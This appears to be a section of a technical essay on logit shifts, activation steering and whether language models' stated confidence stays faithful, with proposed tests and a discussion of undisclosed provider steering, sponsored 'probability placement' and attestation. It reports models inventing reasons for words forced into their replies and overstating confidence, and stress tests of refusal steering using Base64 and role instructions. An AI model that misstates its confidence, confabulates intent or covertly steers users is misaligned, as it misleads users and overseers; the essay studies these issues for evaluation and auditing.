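### Probabilities before and after the shift

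The probabilities recorded after a shift give the chance that the software picks each token. With 2 added to Canberra's logit, someone who asks the question 1,000 times will get Canberra about 650 times. These probabilities are useful for predicting how often a deployed system will give an answer, but they don't measure confidence that the answer is true. If a format rule permits only one token, for example, that token gets a probability of 1 whatever the model has learned.

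The probabilities before the shift are the better evidence of what the model learned, because they come from the unmodified distribution. A calibration test of the unmodified model also applies only to them. In the 100-question example, they would still be 0.70 and still calibrated, because the shift changed no answers.

Once a shift changes the model's answers, neither the original probabilities nor the shifted ones reliably measure confidence in them. Suppose answers the model gives a probability of 0.20 are right 20% of the time, and a shift raises some of them to 0.65. If the scores used for the shift are unrelated to the facts, about 20% of the promoted answers will be right, so 0.20 is the correct confidence and 0.65 is far too high. If the scores come from an atlas, perhaps 95% will be right, and both numbers are too low. To get a usable confidence, a developer has to check answers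 produced with the shift on and fit a new correction to the results, as Tomov and colleagues do for unshifted models.

In a long text, the shift also affected the choice of earlier tokens, on which later probabilities depend. A user who wants the model's original probabilities for the answers to a question therefore needs a separate run with no shift at any step.

A user who has the probabilities from both before and after the shift can calculate the shift. Canberra's log-odds against Sydney are −1.25 before and 0.75 after, so the software added 2. A user who has only the later probabilities but knows the shift can recover the earlier ones, except for tokens whose probability a mask has reduced to zero.

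Some methods combine a probability with a confidence estimate into a single score that hides both. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) scores the seven most probable tokens by a weighted average of the token's probability and a confidence estimate computed from the model's activations. With equal weights, a token with a probability of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.30 scores 0.45, and so does one with a probability of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.60. The score is enough to choose a token, but a user who wants to judge the answer needs both numbers. Other methods can compare two distributions without letting the comparison affect the text. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts contrastive decoding in this way to measure the model's uncertainty when it answers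 questions.

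## Whether stated confidence can still be trusted

Most people who use a language model never see its token probabilities, so they can judge how far to rely on an answer only by what the model writes about it, such as "I am 90% sure". For a time, research suggested that these statements were the better guide. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities.

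Later results are more mixed. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities for Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20. But token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, compared with 74% for stated confidence. Fitting a temperature can often reduce the calibration error of token probabilities, so the calibration advantage of stated confidence may be easy to remove.

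These comparisons used models with unshifted logits. There are three ways that shifting the logits can make a statement like "I am 90% sure" no longer reflect what the model learned.

### Words, answers and reasoning

A shift can act directly on the words that state confidence. Suppose a model has answered a question and is about to rate its confidence in the answer. It gives "90%" a probability of 0.3, "70%" a probability of 0.5 and "50%" a probability of 0.2, and each is a single token. Over many runs, its stated confidence averages 72%. If a score for assertive style adds 2 to the logit of "90%", that token's probability rises to 0.76 and the average rises to about 84%, although the answer and the model's internal activity up to that point are unchanged.

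A shift can also change the answer before the model rates its confidence in it. If a shift makes the model answer "Canberra", the stated confidence may accurately reflect what the model learned about Canberra, but the reader can't tell from it that the model would probably have said "Sydney" without the shift.

In the remaining case, the shift changes earlier reasoning, which can affect both the answer and the rating even if the software applies no shift to either of them. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and reasons in writing before it answers. A score for brevity removes a sentence it would otherwise have written, which said that a country's largest city is often not its capital. The model then answers Sydney and says it is 95% sure.

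Turning the shift off before the model rates its confidence protects only the words of that rating. A fixed list of biases applied throughout a reply can do all three kinds of damage at once.

### How a model arrives at a figure

How much a changed answer matters depends on how the model produces its stated confidence. It might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate as it finishes the answer, store it, and read it back later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose a confidence level such as "Almost certain".

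They focused on the line break after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so its activity there can't depend on a later request for a confidence rating. Yet steering that activity towards high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating, while the same steering one token later had no effect. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating. This pattern would be expected if the model stores a confidence estimate at the line break and retrieves it later.

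Steering might only have shown that the line break holds information about the answer. To check, the researchers copied the line-break activity from a question with a low confidence rating into a run on a question with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings caused no comparable fall.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also blocked the model's access to particular parts of the text when it gave its rating. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the stored estimate had already spread to other tokens. They conclude that stored confidence is the main mechanism in the cases they studied, but perhaps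 not the only one.

Token probabilities explained little of the model's stated confidence. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation, while activity at the line break explained 38% (near 75% in another analysis in the paper). This comparison somewhat favours the line break, because a probe there can use thousands of numbers rather than six. The interventions are more convincing. The model computes the logits for the answer's first word at the token just before the answer, and steering or disrupting activity there had no effect on stated confidence.

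The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematical and academic questions. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning, so disrupting the line break alone had little visible effect. In such a model, a shift during the reasoning could affect the final rating through several paths.

### An evaluation, but a lenient one

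If the model evaluates finished answers, it should sometimes reject its own. Under greedy decoding, a model that used only its token probabilities would have no basis for doing so, because it has just picked the most probable token at each step.

In the trivia study, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject. The confidence it had stated earlier was a much better predictor. When a wrong answer that Gemma accepted was compared with one that it rejected, the accepted answer had the higher confidence rating 74% of the time. Stated confidence therefore carries some information that the answer's probability does not, though Gemma still accepted most of its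 wrong answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on confidence estimates. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and, in a separate run, rated their answers. The models then got the same questions with an option to abstain. The researchers also corrected the token probabilities with a temperature fitted to 1,000 other questions.

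For all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the corrected probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, steering the internal activity towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and steering it towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

Token probabilities and stated confidence are therefore partly independent measures, but they could still come from a single source, just as two imprecise thermometers each add information about the same temperature. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that both measures were incomplete readings of a richer internal state. In practice, correcting the token probabilities by shifting logits doesn't correct the stated confidence, or vice versa.

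### Being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar (2026) give a less favourable account in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model states. They did this for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using questions about mathematics, general knowledge and popular misconceptions.

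In Qwen's pretrained version, one probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the other explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the probes relied on different directions in the model's activity. The cosine between these directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means they coincide, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposed. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its chance of being right but doesn't use it when it states a confidence.

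That may be too strong. The probes' directions are roughly as unrelated as chance would make them, since two random directions among Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. But the values along two unrelated directions can still rise and fall together. If questions that score high on one also tend to score high on the other, stated confidence remains informative. The result also depends on the method, as the cosine reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar compared the average activity of high and low groups instead of fitting probes.

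When the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the cosine was much lower, falling as far as −0.63, so activity typical of high stated confidence was opposed to activity typical of high accuracy. People usually ask for an answer and a rating together, so this problem may affect ordinary use. But the two prompts ask for different text, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself caused the reversal.

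Miao and Ungar's results may differ from those on Gemma because the models were asked different questions. Their separate confidence prompt had the model rate its chance of answering correctly without giving an answer, while Gemma rated an answer already in the text. Gemma 3 27B is also about four times the size of the models Miao and Ungar used.

Both lines of work show that the confidence words can be changed separately from the answers. Steering lowered Mistral's average stated confidence on trivia questions from 56.2% to 34.5%, or raised it to 94.5%. Mistral produced no answers in these runs, so these changes did not reflect a change in how well it answered. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, its accuracy fell. A logit shift applied only to the confidence words, after the answer, could not cause such a drop.

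Changing a model's stated confidence can also make it more trustworthy. Miao and Ungar used a probe to read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then steered the stated confidence to match. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. In principle, a logit shift could do the same by favouring "60%" whenever the probe gives 0.60. That would move the output away from the unmodified distribution but bring the stated confidence closer to the knowledge that can be recovered from the model.

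### A word forced into the reply

A model might also judge an answer by checking whether it is the one it was about to give. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.1. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model read a sentence and a request for the word it brought to mind.
2. Lindsey wrote the reply for it, using a random word such as "bread".
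3. Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Typically, it called the word an accident.
4. In other runs, Lindsey added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. The model then more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason.

Injecting a different word's pattern served as a control to show that the effect depended on the pattern matching the forced reply, not just on the disturbance. Injecting the matching pattern after the reply, while the model was processing the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The model's judgment of whether the reply was its own therefore seems to depend on activity from before the reply.

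Lindsey graphs how often the models disowned the word but gives no percentages in the text. After injection, the rate fell most for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it fell less for many of the other models. The paper's success rate of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had injected into its activity.

Each condition used 50 sentence-word pairs and one prompt format, and another Claude model judged the replies. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and notes that models never encounter injected activity in training. The wording of the question may matter too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that someone may have tampered with its replies and allows only "me" or "not me" as an answer. None of these questions is about how likely the reply is to be true, so a model could correctly deny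 writing "Canberra" and still assign a high probability to Canberra being the capital.

### If a shift imposes the answer

These accounts lead to different predictions for an answer that a logit shift has imposed. Suppose a shift makes the model give one of the less likely answers in the Australian example, and the shift is removed before the model rates that answer.

| Basis of stated confidence | Shift imposes Canberra | Shift imposes Melbourne |
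|---|---|---|
| The answer's token probability | About 20% | About 10% |
| An evaluation of the finished answer | High, if the model recognises it as right | Low, if the model recognises it as wrong |
| A habit of sounding sure | Same as for Sydney | Same as for Sydney |
| A comparison with the answer it had prepared | Lower than for Sydney | Lower still |

The probabilities in the first row are the original ones because the shift happens outside the model. Nothing in the model's activity indicates that Canberra's probability rose to 0.65.

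The work on Gemma mostly supports the second row, and partly the third, because the model accepted many of its own errors. If that is right, stated confidence can remain fairly reliable even when the shift changes the answer. The model would still be using what it learned to judge an answer that came from elsewhere, and low confidence would be a useful warning that the shift had made it give an answer it could recognise as false.

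If the model compared its answer with the one it had prepared, its stated confidence would also drop, but this warning would be less useful because it would appear for right answers as well as wrong ones. The drop should be smaller than for "bread", since Canberra was already the model's second choice. A logit shift doesn't change the activity before the answer, so the model could still detect any mismatch. Activation steering that starts earlier could remove the warning, because it can change what the model prepares to say. Lindsey used injections to do this.

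None of these studies shifted the logits of an answer and then asked the model for its confidence. Part of the question can be studied without doing so. If the shift is turned off before the model rates its answer, it will rate "Canberra" the same whether the shift produced that answer or the model sampled it unaided, because the text it reads is the same. The reliability of that rating therefore depends on how well the model rates its own less likely answers. The trivia experiments on Gemma used greedy decoding, so they mostly show how well it rates its most likely answers.

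The nearest evidence on other answers comes from a test by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, who planted wrong answers. For 1,929 trivia questions, they had GPT-4o write three wrong answers (one plausible, one obviously wrong and one from an unrelated field) and asked Gemma whether each was correct. Their published measures of sensitivity and bias imply that Gemma accepted about 31% of the plausible wrong answers and under 1% of the unrelated ones, compared with 68% of its own errors. The low acceptance rate may partly reflect the prompt, which called each planted answer "The candidate's answer", whereas an answer imposed during decoding would look like the model's own. The planted answers may also have been easier to reject than Gemma's own errors, which were the answers it had found most convincing.

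This difference affects how reliable the model's approval is after a shift. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly by default, and given its acceptance rates, about 82% of the answers it approved were right. Suppose a shift cuts accuracy to 50%. If the model accepts the new errors as readily as its own, only 59% of approved answers would be right. If it accepts them at the rate for plausible planted answers, 76% would be. Both figures assume that the model still accepts 98% of right answers. In either case, its approval would sound the same to the user but be less reliable than before.

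### Whether models notice a change as they write

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested a cruder change made during decoding. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word and let the model continue. This has the same effect as a logit shift large enough to force that word. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 openly available models, which had about 2 to 72 billion parameters.

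Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been substituted, and between 1% and 46%, depending on the model, mentioned that something was out of place. Replies that explained the odd word usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke or the user's question. Gemma 4 31B, when asked for the capital of Australia with "canoe" in place of "the", began "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected this to Canberra.

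Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the substituted word. Much of this was probably unavoidable, since the software kept replacing "the" for the rest of the reply. In all 19 models, average surprisal was higher for tokens after a substitution than for tokens in an ordinary answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The size of this rise didn't match how often replies mentioned the change. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, and 13% of its replies mentioned the change, while Qwen2.5 14B had a rise a third as large, and 46% of its replies did. A substitution can thus affect a model's probabilities even when the reply never mentions it, which fits the finding that a model's entropy on its own text differs from its entropy on other text.

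A realistic shift would be harder to notice, because it mostly picks words that were already plausible under the model. A model's failure to comment is therefore poor evidence that its output is unchanged. But Cetoli measured whether models commented, not how confident they said they were, and a model that never mentions a substitution might still give the resulting answer a lower confidence rating.

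Altered reasoning is probably the hardest case for both the reader and the model. Cetoli cites two studies in which researchers changed a model's written reasoning and then asked whether anyone had tampered with it. Both found only modest detection rates. If the altered passage reads naturally and supports the answer, the model may well approve the finished answer when evaluating it, since the passage is part of the text it evaluates.

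## How to test whether an intervention has distorted the output

Someone who can run a model with and without a shift can measure most of the effects described so far. They need to keep the checkpoint, prompt and temperature the same, state which standard of faithfulness they are using, and choose the strength of the shift using questions that aren't in the test. They can learn much less if they see only a hosted model's answers, and collecting more answers won't show where a preference came from.

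### Scoring the same text twice

The most direct measurement takes a text that the model wrote under the shift and computes each token's probability twice, with the shift and without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows how much the shift favoured the token that the software picked. Cohen and colleagues average this difference over all the places where a given token appears and call the result its intervention score:

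$$S(v) = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{t:\,y_t = v} \log\frac{P_{\text{served}}(v \mid y_{<t})}{P(v \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here *nᵥ* is the number of places where token *v* appears, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position *t*.

The score can differ greatly from the bias that someone added, because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of the others. Adding 2 to Canberra's logit raises its log-probability by only 1.18 and lowers Sydney's and Melbourne's by 0.82 each, although their logits don't change. The effect is larger in the list that Cohen and colleagues trained for accuracy. Its lowest bias was −0.00025, yet some tokens had scores as low as −3.36. Almost all of that drop occurred because the list raised the logits of other tokens.

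The average difference over all tokens in texts generated with the shift applied estimates the per-token KL divergence of the served distribution from the unmodified one. In the Australian example, this average is 0.47 nats.

However, scoring only texts written under the shift can miss words that the shift suppresses. If it bans "Canberra", the word never appears in those texts, and Cohen and colleagues give tokens that never appear a score of zero. In their sample, 122,517 of Llama's 128,256 tokens got a zero for this reason. The tester should therefore also score texts that the model wrote without the shift. "Canberra" still appears in those, and its log-probability under the shift would be extremely low.

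### Separating facts from phrasing

Cohen and colleagues sorted the tokens by score and subject. The accuracy list made 137 tokens more likely and 5,602 less likely. The largest average rise, 1.66, was for two strings that end a solution. Connectives such as "Moreover" and "Therefore" fell by 0.73 on average, but arbitrary numbers fell by only 0.05. They conclude that the list mostly favours tidy solutions that stop at the answer, and that it does not supply the mathematics.

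Sorting the vocabulary in this way can miss factual changes. Cohen and colleagues group "not" with words like "the" and "this", but adding or removing "not" reverses a claim. A digit can be part of the answer or just a step number. It is safer to label positions in finished texts, marking the names, dates, quantities and negations that a factual claim depends on. Whoever does the labelling shouldn't see the scores.

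Factual and stylistic positions also need separate averages. In a 200-token answer, a change of 2 nats at the one token that names a city adds only 0.01 nats to the overall average. A watermark could easily produce a larger average without changing any facts.

### Counting changed answers

Log-probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer, so the tester should also count how many answers change. The most informative questions are those the unmodified model answers the same way in several wordings, since a changed answer there is less likely to be a chance effect of phrasing. Suppose the unmodified model answers 500 questions consistently across five wordings. The tester asks each one in a sixth wording, with and without the intervention, and finds that 25 answers (5%) differ.

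Another 500 questions would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 25 of 500 answers change, the observed rate is 5% and the 95% interval runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. If none change, the upper limit is still about 0.8%. Asking the same 500 questions in five wordings doesn't provide 2,500 independent results, because a model that changes its answer to a question in one wording is likely to do so in others.

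Some answers may change even without the shift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that hosted models return slightly different log-probabilities for the same input, and sampling adds much more variation. Running the unmodified model twice shows how many changes to expect without the shift. If 10 of the 500 answers differ between those two runs, the shift probably accounts for only some of the 25 changes.

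The tester should also record the direction of each change. Suppose 15 wrong answers became right, 5 right ones became wrong, and 5 wrong ones became different wrong ones. Accuracy would rise by only 2 points, although 25 answers changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time.

The test is less sensitive if it includes only questions the model answers consistently, because a shift of fixed size mostly reverses low-confidence answers. Questions with inconsistent answers therefore need a separate count, with more unmodified runs to measure how much those answers normally vary.

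### Comparing confidence

For each answer, the tester records the token probability before and after the intervention and whether the answer is right. The overall calibration error can hide severe miscalibration in the answers that changed. If 25 of 500 answers changed, and those 25 have a probability of 0.65 after the intervention but only 20% are right, they add at most 0.0225 to the overall error. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately for the changed answers shows the 0.45 gap, though 25 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

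Testing whether the shift has distorted stated confidence takes four runs, one for each combination of the shift being on or off for the answer and on or off for the rating. If the average rating rises from 72% to 84% when the shift is on only for the rating, the shift has changed the words the model uses to state its confidence. If the average rises when the shift is on only for the answer, the model is rating different answers, and the tester needs to check whether the new answers are right more often. A fifth run, with the shift on only during the reasoning, tests the remaining possibility, that the shift makes stated confidence misleading by changing the reasoning.

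### Three controls

A shift can have a useful effect for an uninteresting reason. Each control below matches the real shift in one respect. If the real shift has an effect that a control lacks, the explanation in the last column of that control's row can't account for it.

| Control | What the tester matches | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift | KL divergence from the unmodified distribution | Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |
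| Simple bias | How often the model gives each answer | The model gives a favoured answer more often, regardless of the question |
| Temperature | Average entropy | The model has only become more or less certain overall |

A random shift matched to the intervention by logit size would be far too weak a control, because adding 2 to a random token from a vocabulary of 128,256 would hardly ever affect the output. The tester should shuffle the scores among tokens plausible at that point, then scale them until the KL divergence matches the intervention's. In the Australian example, adding 2.13 to Melbourne's logit gives the same KL divergence (0.47 nats) as adding 2 to Canberra's, and makes Melbourne the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.48. Both shifts change the answer, so the tester should compare their accuracy over many questions rather than the number of answers they change.

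Even a properly scaled random control may not be enough to show that an intervention's effect is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared a steering direction with others of equal size, measuring each effect as a share of the effect of repeatedly inserting the model's own activity from a correct prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intended direction had 54% of that effect and a random one 18%, but a direction built for a different task had 67%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intended direction had 82%, and the direction for another task had almost no effect. For a logit shift from an expert model, the corresponding control would be an expert trained on an unrelated subject.

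The simple bias would have revealed the push towards "yes" that Yin and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues used a related control, grouping tokens with similar spelling into 32 clusters and learning one bias for each. On a test of 45 hard science questions, the unmodified model got 10 right, the clustered version 11 and the full list 13. A difference of two or three questions is well within sampling error. The results on 5,000 mathematics problems are better evidence that the gain depended on particular tokens, because the full list raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1% while the clustered version stayed close to the unmodified model.

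For the temperature control, the tester finds the temperature at which the unmodified model has the same average entropy as the shifted model. In the Australian example, this temperature is about 0.96. Sydney's probability is then 0.71, so the temperature difference can't explain a change to Canberra.

### A changed answer and a changed belief

A model that gives a new answer may still use the old one in later computation. Shih and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a state. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to write down the state after each move. They then altered the internal activity at the place where a model had written that bit, so that the activity represented the opposite value while the text stayed the same.

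If the model used the altered value in later computation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for control edits. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the result changed to match. They also inserted activity from another run that had continued differently. In the first version, the model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. The model was therefore computing from the edited value, not just producing a different output.

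Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama ten worked examples of a language task with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might go with the Spanish for "cat". Ordinary steering still made the models more likely to do the task correctly. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference in activity between the shuffled and correct prompts. When scaled down to that typical difference, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. Inserting the activity from the correct prompt at that one layer did no better. Steering had changed the answers without recreating the state that normally produces them, at least at the layer they tested.

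They also checked whether steering followed an answer's meaning or its label. The correct answer went with label 0 in one version of a prompt and label 1 in the other. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be the changes that steering causes in the log-odds of label 0 against label 1 in the two versions. Then

$$\text{meaning part} = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad \text{label part} = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

If steering favoured whichever label stood for the correct answer, the meaning part would be positive, but it was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. The label part was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93% of cases and Llama in only 70%. The meaning part was more negative when only cases that the models solved under both assignments were included, so Llama's mistakes don't explain the result.

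### Applying these tests to logit shifts

Both tests need a different interpretation when someone has shifted the logits, because the label test then shows where the scores come from. Adding 2 to the logit of label 0 makes *g*₀ and *g*₁ both equal 2, so the meaning part is 0 and the label part is 2. An expert model that reads the prompt could instead favour label 0 in one version and label 1 in the other, which would make the meaning part 2 and the label part 0. That would be a perfect result, but it would show that the expert had used the label assignment in the prompt, not that the main model's own preference had changed.

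The test of later computation also works differently, because a logit shift affects later steps only through the chosen token. To see how the model uses that token, a tester can use the shift to make the model answer "Canberra", turn the shift off, and ask follow-up questions that have different answers for Sydney and Canberra, such as whether the capital is on the coast. Placing an argument for Sydney just before the forced answer would show whether the model's later replies follow the answer or the argument.

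If the follow-up replies fit Canberra, the model is using the text already in the conversation. It would do the same if a person had typed "Canberra" into the reply, so the test should include a run with the typed answer for comparison. In a new conversation without the shift, the model will answer Sydney as often as before. These results don't show whether the model had also learned that Canberra is the capital. Probes, other wordings and reasoning without the shift can help to answer that, ideally before the tester knows which answers the shift will change.

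### Steering as a change in prior odds

A more favourable account of steering treats it as a change in belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether they agreed with statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the strength of the steering and the number of examples in the prompt that answered in the persona's manner. In their account, the examples act as evidence and steering changes the odds from which the model starts:

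$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the starting log-odds, and *a*, γ and α are fitted to the data. For example, if *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number needed to 4.

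Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities. The pattern broke down when steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them.

Bigelow and colleagues measured answers, not how later computation used them, so a good fit doesn't show that a belief changed in Shih and colleagues' sense. By definition, a logit shift adds a constant to the log-odds between two tokens. A shift applied to a single answer could therefore fit the steering part of the formula perfectly without changing the model's internal activity.

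A fixed bias towards "Yes" can't explain their result, because the persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so the bias would help on one half and hurt on the other. The steering probably acted on something closer to the persona. Shih and colleagues' vectors came from different tasks and a different method, so both results could hold for the steering that each group studied.

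The formula implies that the same logit shift may change nothing after a short prompt, where the log-odds are far from zero, but reverse the answer after a longer prompt that has brought them close to zero. A tester should therefore keep the shift's strength fixed while varying the prompt's length and the evidence in it.

### Reliability under stress

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested activation steering in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They chose a single strength for each method on separate data and kept it for every later test. To pass, a method had to control the intended behaviour, preserve scores on unrelated tests, and keep working when the prompt changed. The changes included role instructions, new templates, translation and Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

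The summary covers two methods on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all steered towards refusing inappropriate requests. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate. On every model, the common method, which adds the difference in activity between opposed prompts, passed the second gate and the other method failed it. Only the common method on Gemma 7B passed the third.

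That pass is weaker evidence than it appears. The third gate divides the average probability of the intended answer under the worst stress by its average probability on ordinary prompts, and for the common method, the worst stress was always Base64.

| | Ordinary prompts | Base64 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
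| Gemma 7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

When prompts were encoded in Base64, all four models scored near 0.5, about what guessing between two options would give. Gemma passed because its score on ordinary prompts was the lowest. These small models may have been unable to read Base64, in which case no steering method could have helped. Testing the unsteered models on the same prompts would help distinguish a failure of steering from a failure to understand the prompt.

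The milder changes had mixed effects. On the refusal test, a role instruction lowered Qwen's score with the common method from 0.66 to 0.61 but raised Llama 2 13B's from 0.75 to 0.86. The study covers only activation steering, but its design also works for logit shifts. A tester can keep the intervention's strength fixed, vary the wording, language and format of the prompts, and run the unmodified model on every version.

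### What an outsider can't determine

Customers of a hosted model usually can't turn off an undisclosed shift, and Camargo shows that they can't detect one from the outputs alone. Let *P* be the model's unmodified distribution and *Q* the distribution that customers observe. Since a suitable shift can produce any distribution, the provider could have reached *Q* by adding log(*Q*/*P*) to each logit, or by using a different model whose weights produce *Q* without a shift. If the two systems' distributions match after every possible beginning of a text, they give every text the same probability, so no number of samples can distinguish them.

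The Australian example includes such a pair, since adding 2 to Canberra's logit gave the same three probabilities as ideal training with a reward for Canberra. A provider could even store a fixed list of biases in the weights, as constants that the model's last layer adds to its logits, without changing the arithmetic.

Camargo uses this result to discuss undisclosed steering. In one hypothetical case, a government requires assistants to favour its framing of certain topics. In another, a company applies a stronger shift to users it expects to be receptive. In a third, which Camargo calls probability placement, a sponsor pays to make an assistant more likely to name its product, pair it with words like "reliable", or mention its rivals' drawbacks. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider does these things.

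An outsider can still test for a preference between brands. Camargo suggests asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B, and then B with A, many times. If it recommends A in 70% of answers when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, it favors A 65% of the time on average, and word order doesn't explain that preference. A sponsor's shift could cause it, but so could the training data, a hidden instruction or A's merits. Repeating the test from different accounts, in different places and on different dates would show whether the preference depends on the user or has changed over time.

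### What more access would add

Log-probabilities make small shifts much easier to detect. Suppose an outsider knows that the unmodified model gives Canberra a probability of 0.20, and the provider adds 0.1 to its logit, which raises the probability to 0.216. An outsider who sees only the answers would need about 4,700 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An outsider who also sees the log-probabilities after the shift could notice it from a single answer, provided the normal variation between runs is well below 0.1.

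*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* examines whether one output token after one short, fixed prompt is enough to reveal changes to a hosted model. It could be enough because retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which should affect the output for almost any prompt. But a logit shift alters no weights, and if it applies only to questions about one product, a test prompt on another subject would not reveal it.

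An outsider can check a hosted system against a reference run of the same model on a machine they control. They need a published checkpoint and the provider's prompt and settings. Without the settings, an honest difference in temperature could look like tampering. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with unknown settings by comparing the returned text with what the claimed model would write under many legitimate ones. It is designed to detect providers that send some requests to a different model. On 26 honest services, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of the responses came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. These results don't show whether it would detect a logit shift, which can leave most of the text looking typical of the claimed model.

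Detecting a departure from the reference doesn't reveal its cause. To help identify the cause, Camargo proposes attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of what it ran. The record would contain the time and cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, the rules for shifting logits, the sampling settings and the serving code. An auditor with access to the provider's files could check that they match the fingerprints and see whether the rules include a shift. A customer who saw only the fingerprints could tell whether the rules had changed since last month, but not how.

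Attestation can prove which decoding rules ran, but not that those rules are fair. The fingerprint of the weights also has to match a checkpoint that someone has examined. Otherwise, a provider could train the model to favor a sponsor and still truthfully attest that it shifts no logits at decoding time.
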